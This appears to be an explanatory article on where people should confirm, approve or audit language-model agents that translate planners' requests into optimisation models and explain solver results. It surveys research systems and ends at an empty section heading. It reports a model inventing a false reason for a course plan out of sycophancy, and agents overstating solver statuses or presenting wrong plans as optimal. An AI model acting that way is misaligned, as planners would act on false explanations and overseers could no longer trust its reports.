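# Human oversight of language-model agents that interpret and act on optimiser outputs

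## How a language-model agent works between a planner and an optimiser

An operational plan sets out what an organisation will make, buy, move or staff over a coming period, such as how many tyres a factory builds on Tuesday or which warehouse supplies which shop. Large organisations compute many of these plans with optimisation software, and some now put a language-model agent between that software and the planner, the person responsible for the plan. The agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools, including the optimisation software, over several steps and acts on the results. It takes a request in ordinary language, changes the calculation to match, runs it, explains the answer and, in some arrangements, puts the plan into effect. Overseeing the agent means deciding at which of these steps a person must confirm, approve, stop or audit what it does.

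### Plans, models and solvers

Suppose a company has two plants. Plant A can make up to 60 units of a product at a cost of 5 each, plant B can make up to 70 at 8 each, and customers need at least 100. How much should each plant make? With *a* and *b* for the two quantities, the question becomes:

minimise 5*a* + 8*b*, subject to *a* ≤ 60, *b* ≤ 70, *a* + *b* ≥ 100, and neither quantity below zero.

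That is an optimisation model, a mathematical description of the decisions, the objective (here cost) and the constraints. A unit from A costs 3 less than a unit from B, so the best plan takes as many units as possible from A, which is 60, and the other 40 from B, at a cost of 300 + 320 = 620. This example can be solved by hand, but a real model can have many thousands of decisions, some of them yes-or-no (run this line or leave it idle), and a program called an optimiser or solver searches for the best plan that the model allows.

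Planners seldom work with the optimisation model directly. They use an advanced planning system, which *SmartAPS* (Yu, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) describes as software for creating, managing and interpreting operational plans. It draws on the company's orders, stock and bills of materials, and presents information in tables and charts. These screens don't cover every question a planner may have, such as why an order is late or what would happen if the company used only the Vancouver plant. To answer such a question, someone has to change a constraint or some data, solve the model again and compare the two plans. Usually a consultant in operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with such models, has done this. Supply chain planners at Huawei named this dependence as their main problem, and an analysis could take one to two days. In a user study, those who tried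 SmartAPS, a chat interface of the kind described above, thought it could reduce that to a few hours, but the paper gives no measured times.

The specialists are scarce because the work usually requires advanced training. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the solver company Gurobi in which 82% of respondents held a master's degree or a doctorate. The computing is also slow. For large operations, consultants often submit a job overnight and read the new plan in the morning. Many companies also revise their plans only weekly, monthly or quarterly, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026), so a problem can go unnoticed between runs.

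### Six handoffs

A handoff is a point where one part of the process passes its result to the next. Suppose the two-plant company plans weekly, and its planner types, "Plant A has lost a line and is down to 50 for the rest of the month. Can we still cover every order?" Six handoffs follow the planner's message.

1. The agent reads the request. It has to arrive at something definite: A's limit is 50, B's limit has not moved, and the need for 100 units stands.
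2. The agent changes the model or its data, replacing *a* ≤ 60 with *a* ≤ 50. In SmartAPS it picks a tool that a consultant has prepared and fills in the number. Other agents write the solver code themselves.
3. The solver runs and returns 50 units from each plant, at a cost of 650.
4. The agent interprets the result for the planner: every order is covered, for 30 more than before.
5. The agent or the planner chooses an action and commits it. To commit is to put a plan into effect, here by ordering 50 units from B instead of 40.
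6. The agent observes the outcome and feeds it back. B ships 45, and the next cycle starts from that.

Designers divide the work in different ways. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) describes an inventory system that uses one agent to read, another to optimise and a third to interpret. Several published systems, including a design in Supply Chain Management Review, stop at interpretation and leave people to commit to a plan. In that design, agents watch live data, rerun forecasts and models when something drifts, and send a recommendation to the planner, who approves and executes it. Even there, the planner no longer handles model parameters or solver settings, because the agent translates between the planner's words and the mathematics.

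The sixth handoff determines whether the loop is open or closed. *Hierarchical Optimization via LLM-Guided Objective Evolution for Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions for a simulated taxi service, where a language model writes the objective that an optimiser uses to assign passengers to cars. The open-loop version queries the language model once, at the start, and keeps that objective for the whole run. The closed-loop version queries it at every step, with the current positions of the taxis and the passengers still waiting. Zhang and colleagues chose the closed loop because they considered it generally better suited to changing conditions. They report waiting times about 16% lower than under the best existing methods, but this compares their whole method with other dispatchers and does not isolate the gain from closing the loop.

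Other writers use "closed loop" more loosely. Wang and Li (2025), in *Large Language Models in Operations Research*, apply it to a repair cycle during model-building, in which the language model writes solver code, runs it and corrects what fails. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (2025), a supply chain case study, applies it to a system that returns its summaries to the planner's screen. Neither use need involve feedback from the warehouse. The stricter sense, in which the result of one planning cycle shapes the agent's next action, matters for oversight because a mistake in one plan can then carry over into later ones. Suppose B shipped 45 units only because a lorry broke down, and the agent records 45 as B's new limit. Next week's model allows 50 from A and 45 from B, which is 95 against a need of 100. The model is therefore infeasible, meaning that no plan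 can meet all its constraints at once, even though B could make 70 all along. Errors that compound like this are hard to trace from the last plan alone.

### What the solver guarantees

A solver that finishes its work guarantees the best answer to the model it received, but not that the model matches what the planner meant. *OptArgus* (2026) catalogues the ways in which a language model can misstate a request, and the two plants can illustrate two of them. If the agent reverses the objective, so that the solver maximises cost, the solver returns 60 units from A and 70 from B, for a total of 860. If the agent instead turns the hard constraint "at least 100" into a penalty of 6 for each missing unit, paying the penalty is cheaper than using B, where a unit costs 8. The solver then returns 60 units from A and none from B, which is 40 units short, for a total of 540 including the penalty. The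 status in both cases is "optimal", and the second plan looks like a saving.

Agents are much worse at repairing this kind of error than at repairing code that crashes. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solver code for a benchmark of industrial problems, then gave it three rounds to reflect on its failures. It corrected 66.7% of the failures that the solver had exposed, where the code did not run or the optimisation model was infeasible. It corrected only 21.4% of the silent failures, where the code ran but returned a value for the wrong problem, and these were more common. This is probably because a wrong objective, unlike a crash, produces no error message.

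*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites a test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems that combined several requirements. The model's code produced a feasible solution 91.1% of the time but a correct formulation only 0.5% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an older model, and the test was built to be hard. Wang and colleagues give a better picture of ordinary work. They tested eleven recent models on 31 tasks from paid consulting projects, using a hidden program to check each delivery against the client's real constraints. The best model passed on 88.39% of tasks and the worst on 45.16%. The deliveries that passed were on average within about 3% of the human experts' solutions or slightly better. The agents therefore optimise about as well as the experts once they have a valid plan, but they are worse at producing one. When annotators traced the errors, plain implementation faults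 were the largest category for only two of the eleven models. Misread constraints, objectives and changes over time made up much of the rest.

The same experiment recorded when the agents asked for help. They could question a simulated client throughout, but 87% to 98% of their questions came before they had written any solver code. The few later questions were often useful. For one model, 71% of the questions it asked after building a complete candidate plan, but before the plan had passed the model's own check, led to a confirmed fix. Across models, 11% to 37% of questions asked at the very start did so. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of late questions, because by then the agent usually has a visible fault to ask about. It still suggests that some misunderstandings become apparent only once there is a plan to examine, so checking the request alone would miss them.

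A mechanical test can catch some silent errors. The survey describes ReLoop, a method that changes the limit in a constraint and checks whether the objective value changes. If customers needed 101 units, the base plan should cost 628 instead of 620. If the cost stays at 620, the demand constraint is probably missing from the model. ReLoop raised the share of correct formulations for Claude Opus from 22.6% to 31.1%, but more than two thirds were still wrong. The objective value can also stay the same when the model is correct. For example, raising B's limit from 70 to 71 changes nothing because the best plan uses only 40 of B's units.

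### Reading a solver's status

A solver returns a status along with any plan, and the statuses mean less than their names suggest. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* defines "optimal" as solved to optimality "subject to tolerances". The tolerance in the sample run in Gurobi's *MIP Logging* is one part in ten thousand, which is small enough for almost any planner. "Infeasible" means the solver has proved that no plan satisfies the constraints, as would happen if the two plants, which can make 130 between them, had to supply 140. "Unbounded" means that the objective can improve without limit, usually because someone left out a constraint. A combined status means that the model is either infeasible or unbounded but the solver has not established which, so an agent that translates it as "no plan is possible" overstates the result.

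"Time limit" causes the most trouble, because it gives only the reason for stopping. JuMP's *Solutions*, the documentation of a widely used modelling package, keeps that reason apart from the question of whether the solver has a plan to return, and lists a timeout with a solution and a timeout without one as separate cases. Where there is a plan, its quality can still be known. On models with whole-number or yes-or-no decisions, the solver keeps the best plan found so far, called the incumbent, and a bound that no plan can beat. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)* calls the difference between the two the gap. Imagine that a solver stopped early on the two-plant problem with an incumbent of 650 and a bound of 610. The planner would know that the plan wastes at most 40. (The true waste is 30, but only a finished run would prove it.)

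In a log that a user posted under the title *Gurobi reports UNKNOWN_RESULT_STATUS when Solution count = 10*, the solver reached its time limit after two minutes with ten solutions, the best within 0.18% of the bound. The status field for that solution read "unknown". An agent could honestly misread such a log as a failure, or, going by the solution count, report an optimal plan. *Accessing the solution*, from the manual for another solver, MOSEK, makes the user responsible for checking a solution's status and quality. When an agent works between the solver and the planner, the agent is that user, and the planner learns of an optimality gap only if the agent's explanation includes it.

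### Where a person can stand

There are six places in the loop for a person. The table sets them against the request about plant A's lost line.

| Place | When | What the person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the restated request | After the agent reads the request | "A is limited to 50 this month; all 100 units are still required" |
| Approving a model change | Before the solver runs | *a* ≤ 60 becomes *a* ≤ 50, and nothing else changes |
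| Reviewing the plan | After the agent interprets the result | 50 from each plant, cost 650, status optimal |
| Authorising the commit | Just before the action | An order to plant B for 50 units |
| Monitoring with power to stop | While actions and outcomes unfold | Orders going out, shipments coming in |
| Auditing afterwards | After the outcome | The record of request, model, plan, approval and order |

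A planner can judge a restated request or a purchase order from knowledge of the business, but approving a model change requires reading constraints, which is work that planners had been sending to consultants. A reviewer would catch the softened constraint described earlier if the summary showed 60 units planned against 100 needed, but might well miss it if the summary showed only a lower cost.

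These arrangements are usually called human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) separates them with a causal test of whether the output takes effect if the person does nothing. If the person must sign off, they are in the loop, even if the signature is routine. If the process runs by default and the person can veto or correct it, they are on the loop. By this test, the first four places in the table are in-the-loop whenever the agent must wait for an answer. It must do so at a confirmation step, where it pauses until a named person accepts something specific. Monitoring is on-the-loop, and so is a review screen that releases the plan after ten minutes without a response. An audit is neither, because the plan has already taken effect.

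Other sources use these terms more loosely. Supply Chain Management Review presents its design as a move to human-on-the-loop planning, yet its planners still approve every response, which puts them in the loop. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that many systems labelled human-in-the-loop are really "AI-in-the-loop", with a person deciding and the software assisting. That is the case when a planner asks SmartAPS a question and then writes the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and observes that the user of an agent now has to prevent harm and authorise actions at once, which applies to the planner too.

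Human review at each place also takes time, so the pace of the loop limits which places are practical. A plan that takes a night to compute can wait an hour for a signature, but a taxi dispatcher that renews its objective at every step can't. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, concedes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. According to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, the framework asks for human approval at significant checkpoints and before specified actions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes doing part of the work before the agent starts. A person would write the rules, the limits and the conditions for escalation, which determine when the agent must stop and pass the case to someone. For the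 two plants, such a rule might hold back any order based on a plan that supplies fewer than 100 units. A validator, an ordinary program that tests plans against fixed rules, could apply this rule instantly and would have caught the plan for 540.

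## Asking questions of a plan: OptiGuide, SmartAPS and OptiChat

Some agents only answer questions about a plan. A planner asks why an order goes to a particular supplier, or what it would cost to close a warehouse for a week, and the agent uses the solver to work out the answer without committing any changes. This is the most cautious way to use an agent, but the first four handoffs can still go wrong, and a planner who believes a wrong answer may order the wrong thing.

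### OptiGuide: new code for each question

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) presents OptiGuide, which Microsoft built for the supply chain of Azure, its cloud business. Azure's planning software decides which supplier's servers go to which data centre, on what date, and where in the building. It solves its optimisation model again every hour on about 500 MB of data. Planners confirm the result or override it, but they often can't see why the software made a given decision, so they ask the engineers who developed it. Before OptiGuide, answering a single what-if question took more than three operators to coordinate the investigation and an on-call engineer to inspect the plan.

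In the paper's example, a small coffee company has three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops. A user asks what would happen if the company banned shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2. OptiGuide then goes through five steps.

1. A component called the coder builds a prompt. It adds example questions, each with the code that answers it, and a description of helper functions that engineers have written.
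2. The language model, GPT-4 in the Azure version, writes code. Here one line is enough, which sets the quantity shipped from supplier 1 to roastery 2 to zero.
3. A safeguard checks that the code is valid. If it finds a fault, it either starts another attempt with a proposed fix or returns an error message.
4. The solver runs the changed model. (For a question about the existing plan, a database query replaces this step.)
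5. The language model receives the solver's output and writes an answer in English, with the new plan and a comparison with the old cost.

The safeguard catches broken code but not working code that answers a different question. Li and colleagues saw cases where the code ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for example because it had matched the wrong piece of text. The question itself can also be ambiguous. In their example, "Can we dock demand xc132 fifteen days earlier?" could mean fifteen days before today, before the planned date or before the deadline. Each reading leads to valid code and a believable cost, and only the planner knows which one was meant. Users can set OptiGuide to display its intermediate steps, but it doesn't wait for anyone to accept them.

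To measure accuracy, Li and colleagues wrote question templates for five problems, including the coffee company, a staffing problem and a delivery route. They filled in the blanks at random and had a GPT model reword the results. Each template usually gave a set of 10 to 30 questions, and the system passed a set only if it answered every question correctly. GPT-4 passed 59% of the sets with no examples in its prompt and 93% with ten examples from the same set. When the examples came from other sets, so that the type of question was new, it passed 84% at best.

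These results are from 2023, and newer models write much better code. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar questions matters more for oversight than the exact figures, because the planner can't tell from a fluent answer whether the question was a familiar one.

The test checked only the final answer, since different code can be equally right. For example, the paper shows that the coffee route can also be banned by setting its shipping cost to ten billion. The two versions agree as long as the coffee can travel some other way. If it can't, the explicit ban makes the model infeasible, while the high cost produces an "optimal" plan that uses the forbidden route. Any planner would notice a cost of ten billion, but a small penalty, like the 6 per missing unit that made the two-plant plan look cheap, is much easier to overlook.

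### Which human leaves the loop

Three of the researchers behind OptiGuide returned to the Azure work two years later. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) says that language models let planners use supply chain tools "without human-in-the-loop". The humans removed are the data scientists and engineers, who could read the code. Planners still confirm that each plan meets business needs and make sure people carry it out.

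That engineer was slow and expensive, and planners sometimes waited days for an answer. But an engineer asked about docking fifteen days earlier could reply "earlier than what?" and then check whether the new constraint matched the planner's answer. According to the chapter, planners and engineers often went through several rounds of discussion. Some of those rounds were presumably spent on misunderstandings of this kind, which the agent now has to resolve or leave to the planner.

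Simchi-Levi and colleagues report an accuracy of around 90% with GPT-4, answers in minutes instead of days, and an estimated 23% reduction in the time planners spent investigating the fulfilment plan. They say the speed does not compromise accuracy, but they give no error rate for the engineers, so that claim is hard to check. At 90% accuracy, a planner who asked ten questions would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if errors were independent.

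Microsoft limited this risk by supporting only the most common what-if questions and showing planners a list of the types the tool can handle. The company monitors accuracy and adds new types gradually. This approach fits the 2023 results, in which the system was most reliable on the types of question it had examples for.

A second Azure tool helps planners work out why the demand for servers has changed, a monthly task that used to take about a week and now takes minutes. The agent writes an email that lists each change, who made it and the input that led to it, and points out possible errors for the planner to review. A planner who doubts an entry can call the person who made the change, whereas an answer such as "the cost would rise by 4%" doesn't show whom to ask.

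The chapter also describes uses beyond answering questions. If a storm closes a factory for seven days, the planner can tell the agent to produce a new plan without that factory. The system has also begun to make its own recommendations, such as adding a transit lane between two locations. The authors are more cautious about letting a language model write a whole optimisation model. They say the technology can't yet do this reliably for a complex industrial setting, and that suitable tools for validating such a model don't exist yet.

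### SmartAPS: tools written in advance

In Huawei's SmartAPS, the language model chooses from a catalogue of tools that experts have written. Planners can use these tools to look up information, compare alternatives, get recommendations and run scenarios. The system retrieves the tools most similar to a planner's request, and the language model extracts the parameters that the chosen tool needs.

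For the planner who reported that plant A had lost a line, a suitable tool would change one plant's limit and solve again. It would need two inputs, the plant and the new limit. "Plant A is down to 50" gives both, but "Plant A has lost a line" leaves out the limit, so the agent has to ask for it. SmartAPS also shows the planner a list of the steps it takes. If a step named plant B, the planner could see the mistake without reading a constraint. How much this helps depends on whether the agent waits for the planner to confirm the steps before it runs the solver.

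Clarifying questions can also miss errors, because a missing value is easy to detect but a wrong one looks complete. When a planner says "fifteen days earlier", the agent has the number 15 and nothing seems to be missing, even though the phrase doesn't say which date to count from. In a catalogue, the expert who wrote the tool has already chosen that date for every planner. This makes the behaviour predictable, but a planner who had another date in mind gets the wrong answer every time.

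Yu and colleagues tested the retrieval step on 150 queries. This test shows whether the system finds the right tool for a request, but not whether the agent then fills in the right plant or explains the result properly. Their user study covered the whole system, but it collected opinions, such as the estimate of time saved. It did not measure how often the answers were correct or whether participants would have noticed a wrong one. Users' ability to notice errors is especially important because SmartAPS is meant for people who would otherwise have asked a consultant.

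### Free code against a fixed catalogue

A catalogue leaves fewer ways to misread a request than code does, but it covers only the questions its designers anticipated. Code can express almost any question, including one the user didn't ask. Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *OptiChat*, then measured what happened when they removed the catalogue.

OptiChat, developed at Purdue University, has four fixed functions. They find the smallest adjustment that would make an infeasible model feasible, look up values, report how sensitive the objective is to a constraint, and re-solve the model after a change of a given size. In "why not" questions, the user proposes an alternative that nobody could have listed in advance, so the language model writes code to answer them. The researchers tested the system with 172 questions about 24 optimisation models. Twenty-nine people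 with at least a year's experience in optimisation drafted the questions and reference answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two OpenAI language models.

| Type of question | o3 with functions | o3 with code only | GPT-4.1 with functions | GPT-4.1 with code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing an infeasible model | 89.7 | 33.3 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| Looking up values | 97.4 | 84.6 | 94.9 | 56.4 |
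| Sensitivity | 94.4 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| What if | 87.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 | 82.1 |
| Why not | no function | 78.4 | no function | 62.2 |

Without the functions, neither model answered any sensitivity question correctly. Chen and colleagues found that the models improvised their own methods where an expert would have read the dual values from the solver. The functions made little difference on what-if questions, and o3 did slightly better without them. The percentages imply about 39 what-if questions, so o3 gained only two correct answers, too few to conclude that writing code is better.

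So a fixed function is most useful when the method takes expertise. When the question only requires changing a number and solving again, a capable model can write the code. Both of these models are old, and newer ones would probably do somewhat better on sensitivity. But a fixed function is also easier to review. An expert can check it once, and after that a reviewer only needs to look at which function the agent chose and what it filled in, whereas new code needs a new review every time.

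The types of error also changed with the stronger model, o3. Nearly half of GPT-4.1's errors were syntax errors, such as code that would not run or a reference to something that did not exist in the optimisation model. Only 22% were logic errors, where the code ran but did not match what the user meant, so the planner would see what looked like an ordinary answer. With o3, 65% were logic errors. GPT-4.1 got 27 questions wrong and o3 got 19 wrong, so o3 made roughly twice as many logic errors, though the counts are small and some of the difference may be chance.

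### When the explanation is wrong

The errors so far have come from the question or the code, but the agent can also run the right calculation and explain it badly, or give a reason without running any calculation. Chen and colleagues report seeing no invented claims in the explanations when the agent had chosen the right function and arguments. "Why not" questions are harder, because the user wants a reason and the solver mostly returns a number or a status.

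One of OptiChat's demonstrations shows the difficulty. The model recommends building two recovery centers, which handle returned goods, and a user asks why one would not be enough. The agent adds a constraint that allows at most one, and the solver reports that the model is infeasible. That result is reliable, but the agent then adds that a single center might not have enough capacity, leading to bottlenecks. This explanation may well be true, though an infeasible status doesn't identify the cause, which could equally be a rule about distances. The paper suggests that an answer like this can persuade managers to give up outdated practices. A manager who accepted it might look for a larger site, which wouldn't help if capacity wasn't the obstacle.

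The agent can also test the wrong alternative. OptiChat's prompt contains worked examples for the model to imitate, and one of them appears to be backwards. The user in the example asks why production cost should not be larger than transportation cost, but the code forces production cost to be smaller, which is presumably already true of the current plan. Suppose the planner of the two plants, whose current plan makes 60 at A and 40 at B for 620, asks, "Why don't we make more at B than at A?" The right test requires B to make at least as much as A. The best plan is then 50 from each, at 650, so the alternative costs at least 30 more. The reversed test requires B to make no more than A, so the solver returns the current plan and the agent reports that the planner's idea would cost nothing extra.

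*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a language model made up the reason for a recommendation. The researchers work on contrastive explanations, which explain why a system recommended one thing and not another. Their software plans degree courses for students, and one plan put Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. They gave a language model the plan and the data and asked why the course was not in semester 3. The model gave the made-up answer that the move would violate the timing of prerequisites for other courses.

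No such violation exists, and the paper's example is small enough to check by hand. The degree has six semesters and starts in autumn. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn, so the last chance to take it is semester 5. Before that, the student needs one of two courses that run only in spring, which means semester 4 at the latest. Programming Fundamentals has to come before either of them, so it can be taken as late as semester 3. Taking it then gives a plan exactly as good as the recommended one, so the correct answer was that there was no particular reason.

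Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute the mistake to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user seems to believe. The question "Why not semester 3?" implies that something is wrong with semester 3. A single example doesn't give an error rate, and a current model might well answer correctly. But planners often ask questions in this form, and optimisation models often have several equally good solutions, so an agent needs a way to detect when the user's assumption is false.

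### Computing the conflict first

Lera-Leri and colleagues use the solver to compare the user's alternative with the current plan before the language model writes anything. Their method turns the alternative into a constraint, such as "Programming Fundamentals is in semester 3", and adds a second constraint that the plan must be at least as good as the current one. The solver then checks whether any plan meets both of these and the original constraints. If one does, the system reports that the alternative is equally good. If none does, the solver extracts an irreducible infeasible subset (IIS), a set of constraints that conflict together but can be met if any one of them is removed.

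Three questions about the two plants show the possible outcomes.

- "Why not make everything at A?" B makes nothing, A can make at most 60, and customers need 100. These three constraints conflict, so the alternative is impossible.
- "Why not make 50 at each?" A makes 50, customers need 100, and the cost may not exceed 620. These conflict as well, but only because of the limit on cost. The alternative is possible and more expensive.
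- Now suppose that a unit from B also cost 5. Then 60 and 40 would cost 500, and so would 50 and 50. There is no conflict, and the agent has nothing to explain away.

A program then uses a template to turn each constraint in the conflict into a sentence, such as "Subject *u* is compulsory", and links the constraints that involve the same decisions. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result a graph of reasons. The language model's only job is to turn this graph into readable prose. It no longer decides whether the alternative is possible. It could still add something false, but it has fewer opportunities to do so, and anyone who doubts the text can compare it with the list.

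The evaluation tested only part of this system. The researchers had gpt-4o, an older model, write explanations for 130 questions about degree plans and project schedules. One version of the prompt included the links between the constraints, and the other listed the same constraints without them. With the links, the explanations mentioned 84% of the relevant reasons for degree plans and 85% for project schedules. Without them, the figures were 64% and 69%. Both versions started from a conflict that the solver had already computed, so the experiment measured the benefit of arranging the reasons and did not compare the method with a language model working alone. It also left out every question whose alternative was equally good, the kind that had produced the invented violation. The design offers sensible protection against that mistake, but nobody has yet measured how well it works with real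 users' questions. The researchers generated their test questions from templates, so the experiment did not test whether the system can turn a planner's own words into the right constraint.

Omissions from the explanations could also mislead a planner. For the question about semester 4, the version without links included only three of the eight reasons. These covered the rules that the course had to come before others and that a student could take it only once. The version left out which courses ran only in spring or only in autumn, and that Operating Systems Programming was compulsory, though a department might be able to change these rules. A planner deciding what to negotiate needs the whole list. Even the whole list covers only one conflict, and a model may contain several, so lifting one of the listed constraints may not make the alternative possible.

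The calculation is usually fast enough for a conversation. For project schedules, computing a conflict took a median of 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds for solving the original problem. The explanations may be hard to read, however. On an index that estimates the years of formal education a reader needs, the degree explanations scored almost 21, which is more than most undergraduates have had. The authors plan a study with students but have not run it.

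### A dual value taken too far

An explanation can also mislead when every number in it is correct. The dual value of a constraint is how much the best objective value changes per unit change in the constraint's limit, and it holds only within a range. In the two-plant model, A's limit is 60 and the best plan costs 620. If A could make 61, it would take over one unit from B, and the company would save 8 − 5 = 3. An agent that reports "each extra unit of capacity at A saves 3" is right.

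Suppose the planner is considering renting a machine that would add 50 units of capacity at A. The agent multiplies 50 by the saving of 3 per unit and predicts a saving of 150. But B makes only 40 units, so A can take over only 40. With a limit of 110, A makes all 100 units that customers need, at a cost of 500. The true saving is 120, and the last ten units of capacity go unused. If the machine costs 130 to rent, the planner expects to gain 20 but loses 10.

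The same value also fails if A loses too much capacity. Each lost unit adds 3 to the cost until A's limit falls to 30. Below that, B would have to make more than its limit of 70, and the model becomes infeasible. The figure of 3 therefore holds only while A's limit is between 30 and 100, and an explanation needs to include that range for the planner to use the figure.

OptiChat has a sensible rule for this. If the user asks how sensitive the cost is to a limit without naming an amount, it reports the dual value. If the user names an amount, such as 50 more units, it changes the limit and solves again, which in this case would give 120. The rule depends on the agent classifying the question correctly, and it can't stop the planner from asking the general question and then multiplying the dual value by an amount. In one of the paper's demonstrations, a manufacturer asks how profit depends on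 production capacity. The agent answers that profit rises by "an impressive 191.20 units" with more overtime capacity at one facility, and the paper concludes that the manufacturer should give that facility priority. The printed answer doesn't include the range of added capacity over which the figure holds. If it held for only two or three units, another facility might be the better choice.

Models with yes-or-no decisions need even more care. Suppose that running plant B incurs a fixed cost of 100 plus the 8 per unit. The first 39 extra units at A save 3 each, but the fortieth saves 103 because B can close. No single per-unit figure describes these savings. For such models, OptiChat tells the user that it does not support sensitivity analysis and suggests asking about a specific change. Of the 24 models in its test, 14 had whole-number or yes-or-no decisions, so this will come up often.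 An agent that writes its own code has no rule against running sensitivity analysis on these models unless someone adds one.

### What the planner still has to check

When an agent only answers questions, the planner has no order to approve. The planner checks the agent's work while reading the reply, and this check is easy to skip. The planner first checks how the agent understood the question, stated in terms the planner uses, such as which plant, how many units, and fifteen days before which date. No validator can make this check, because the intended meaning isn't written down anywhere.

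After that, the planner should look at the alternative plan as well as its cost. If the question was about making more at B than at A, the planner should check that B makes more than A in the plan the agent tested. This would reveal a reversed test, and a program could make the same comparison. The quantities would also show any unmet demand. If the answer gives a saving per unit, the planner should ask again with the actual number of units. If it gives a reason, the planner should find out whether the solver computed the conflict or the language model supplied a plausible explanation, and a good interface would show which.

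It isn't clear how many wrong answers these checks would catch. None of the evaluations of these four systems gave planners a mixture of right and wrong answers and counted how many of the wrong ones they spotted. Planners know their business well, which should help them notice a wrong plant or an implausible date. But they use these tools because they can't read the model themselves, and most of them probably wouldn't notice a missing constraint that changes the cost by 2%.

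How carefully a planner checks an answer should depend on what they intend to do with it. Someone who is only curious about a scenario can accept an error rate of 10%. Before the planner rents the machine or moves an order, it is worth having someone enter the change in the live planning system, without using the agent's code, and compare the two costs. If they differ, either the data have changed since the agent's run or the agent answered a different question from the one the planner asked.

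## Changing the model when no plan is feasible: OptiRepair

A what-if question leaves the company's own model unchanged. But if that model becomes infeasible, the planner has no plan to ask about. An agent allowed to edit the model can then produce a plan, but only by loosening or removing at least one of the model's constraints.

### One conflict, four repairs

Suppose a fire at plant A cuts its limit from 60 units to 10. Plant B can still make 70, so the company can make only 80 of the 100 units it needs. The solver reports that the model is infeasible and can compute an IIS, which here contains A's limit of 10, B's limit of 70 and the demand for 100 units. Loosening any one of them far enough makes the model feasible again.

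| Repair | New plan | Cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A's cap | 100 from A, none from B | 500 | The cap was a mistake |
| Raise A's cap to 30 | 30 from A, 70 from B | 710 | A can find 20 more units |
| Raise B's limit to 90 | 10 from A, 90 from B | 770 | B can add a shift |
| Cut demand to 80 | 10 from A, 70 from B | 610 | Customers accept 20 fewer units |

The solver returns "optimal" for all four repairs. An agent that chose the cheapest would delete the cap and schedule a burnt plant to make ten times what it can. The next cheapest leaves customers short, and it looks cheap only because the model assigns no cost to lost sales. Choosing the smallest change doesn't identify a single repair either, since the last three each change one number by 20. The right choice depends on how soon A can reopen, whether B has the staff and which customers would wait. Plant managers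 and the sales team know these things, but the model doesn't include them, so choosing a repair is a business decision even when it changes only one number.

### How OptiRepair works

*OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested whether language models can make such repairs. Its optimisation models describe supply chains with two to five stages, from factory to retailer, over 12 to 24 periods. The average model has 162 constraints and the average IIS has about 12, so the conflicts are much harder to read than the one above.

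In the first phase, the agent receives the code, the IIS and a description of the intended model. It chooses one action at a time, such as loosening a constraint, deleting it or changing a number. The solver runs again after each action, and if the model is still infeasible, the agent gets a new IIS. The phase ends when the solver returns "optimal" or after 20 steps.

In the second phase, a validator tests the new plan with five checks from inventory theory.

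1. Stock at each stage stays fairly steady, with a standard deviation of at most twice its mean.
2. Orders don't swing much more than customer demand as they pass up the chain, a problem known as the bullwhip effect. Their variance may be at most three times that of demand.
3. The retailer doesn't hold a large stock while the stages above it hold almost none.
4. The cost of holding stock doesn't rise from the retailer towards the factory, and the costs in the model match the specification.
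5. Orders don't jump. The largest change from one period to the next stays below five times the average order.

If a plan fails, the agent receives a description of the problem and can try again, up to three times.

### How often the repairs worked

The researchers took working optimisation models, planted one of ten kinds of error in each, and gave 284 of the damaged models to 22 general-purpose language models. They also trained two small language models for the task, and the table includes the better one.

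| Language model | Feasible plan (%) | Feasible and passed the checks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 general models | 27.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Small model trained for the task | 97.2 | 81.7 |

The averages slightly overstate how often the models repaired infeasible problems. Thirty of the 284 problems were feasible from the start and had only a cost error, so the general models probably repaired closer to one in five of the infeasible ones. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested and would probably do better. The study didn't have human analysts attempt the same problems.

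About one in four of the general models' feasible plans still failed a check after the extra attempts. Without three models that mostly failed to answer in the required format, the figure is about 13%. But it is just over 20% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which restored feasibility most often. These two also got further with the harder problems, which may explain part of the difference.

An IIS helps most when the faulty number is in one of the constraints it lists. GPT-5.2 fully repaired 73% of the models with an impossible stock balance, where the IIS directly identified the fault. It fully repaired only 7% of the models with inflated demand, where the conflict appeared elsewhere in the chain.

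The small models did much better, but they had trained on the same ten kinds of fault in other supply chains. In one printed transcript, the trained model identifies the fault by the benchmark's code for it. The result shows that training helps with known faults, but it's less clear how these models would handle a fault outside the ten.

Every test problem also had a known correct repair, because the researchers had planted the error themselves. After the fire at plant A, there is no error to find, since the model is right and the company can't make 100 units. OptiRepair has no good response to that. None of the agent's eight possible actions is to ask a person. In some settings, such as radiotherapy, every possible repair may be unacceptable, in which case the agent should stop.

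### What the five checks miss

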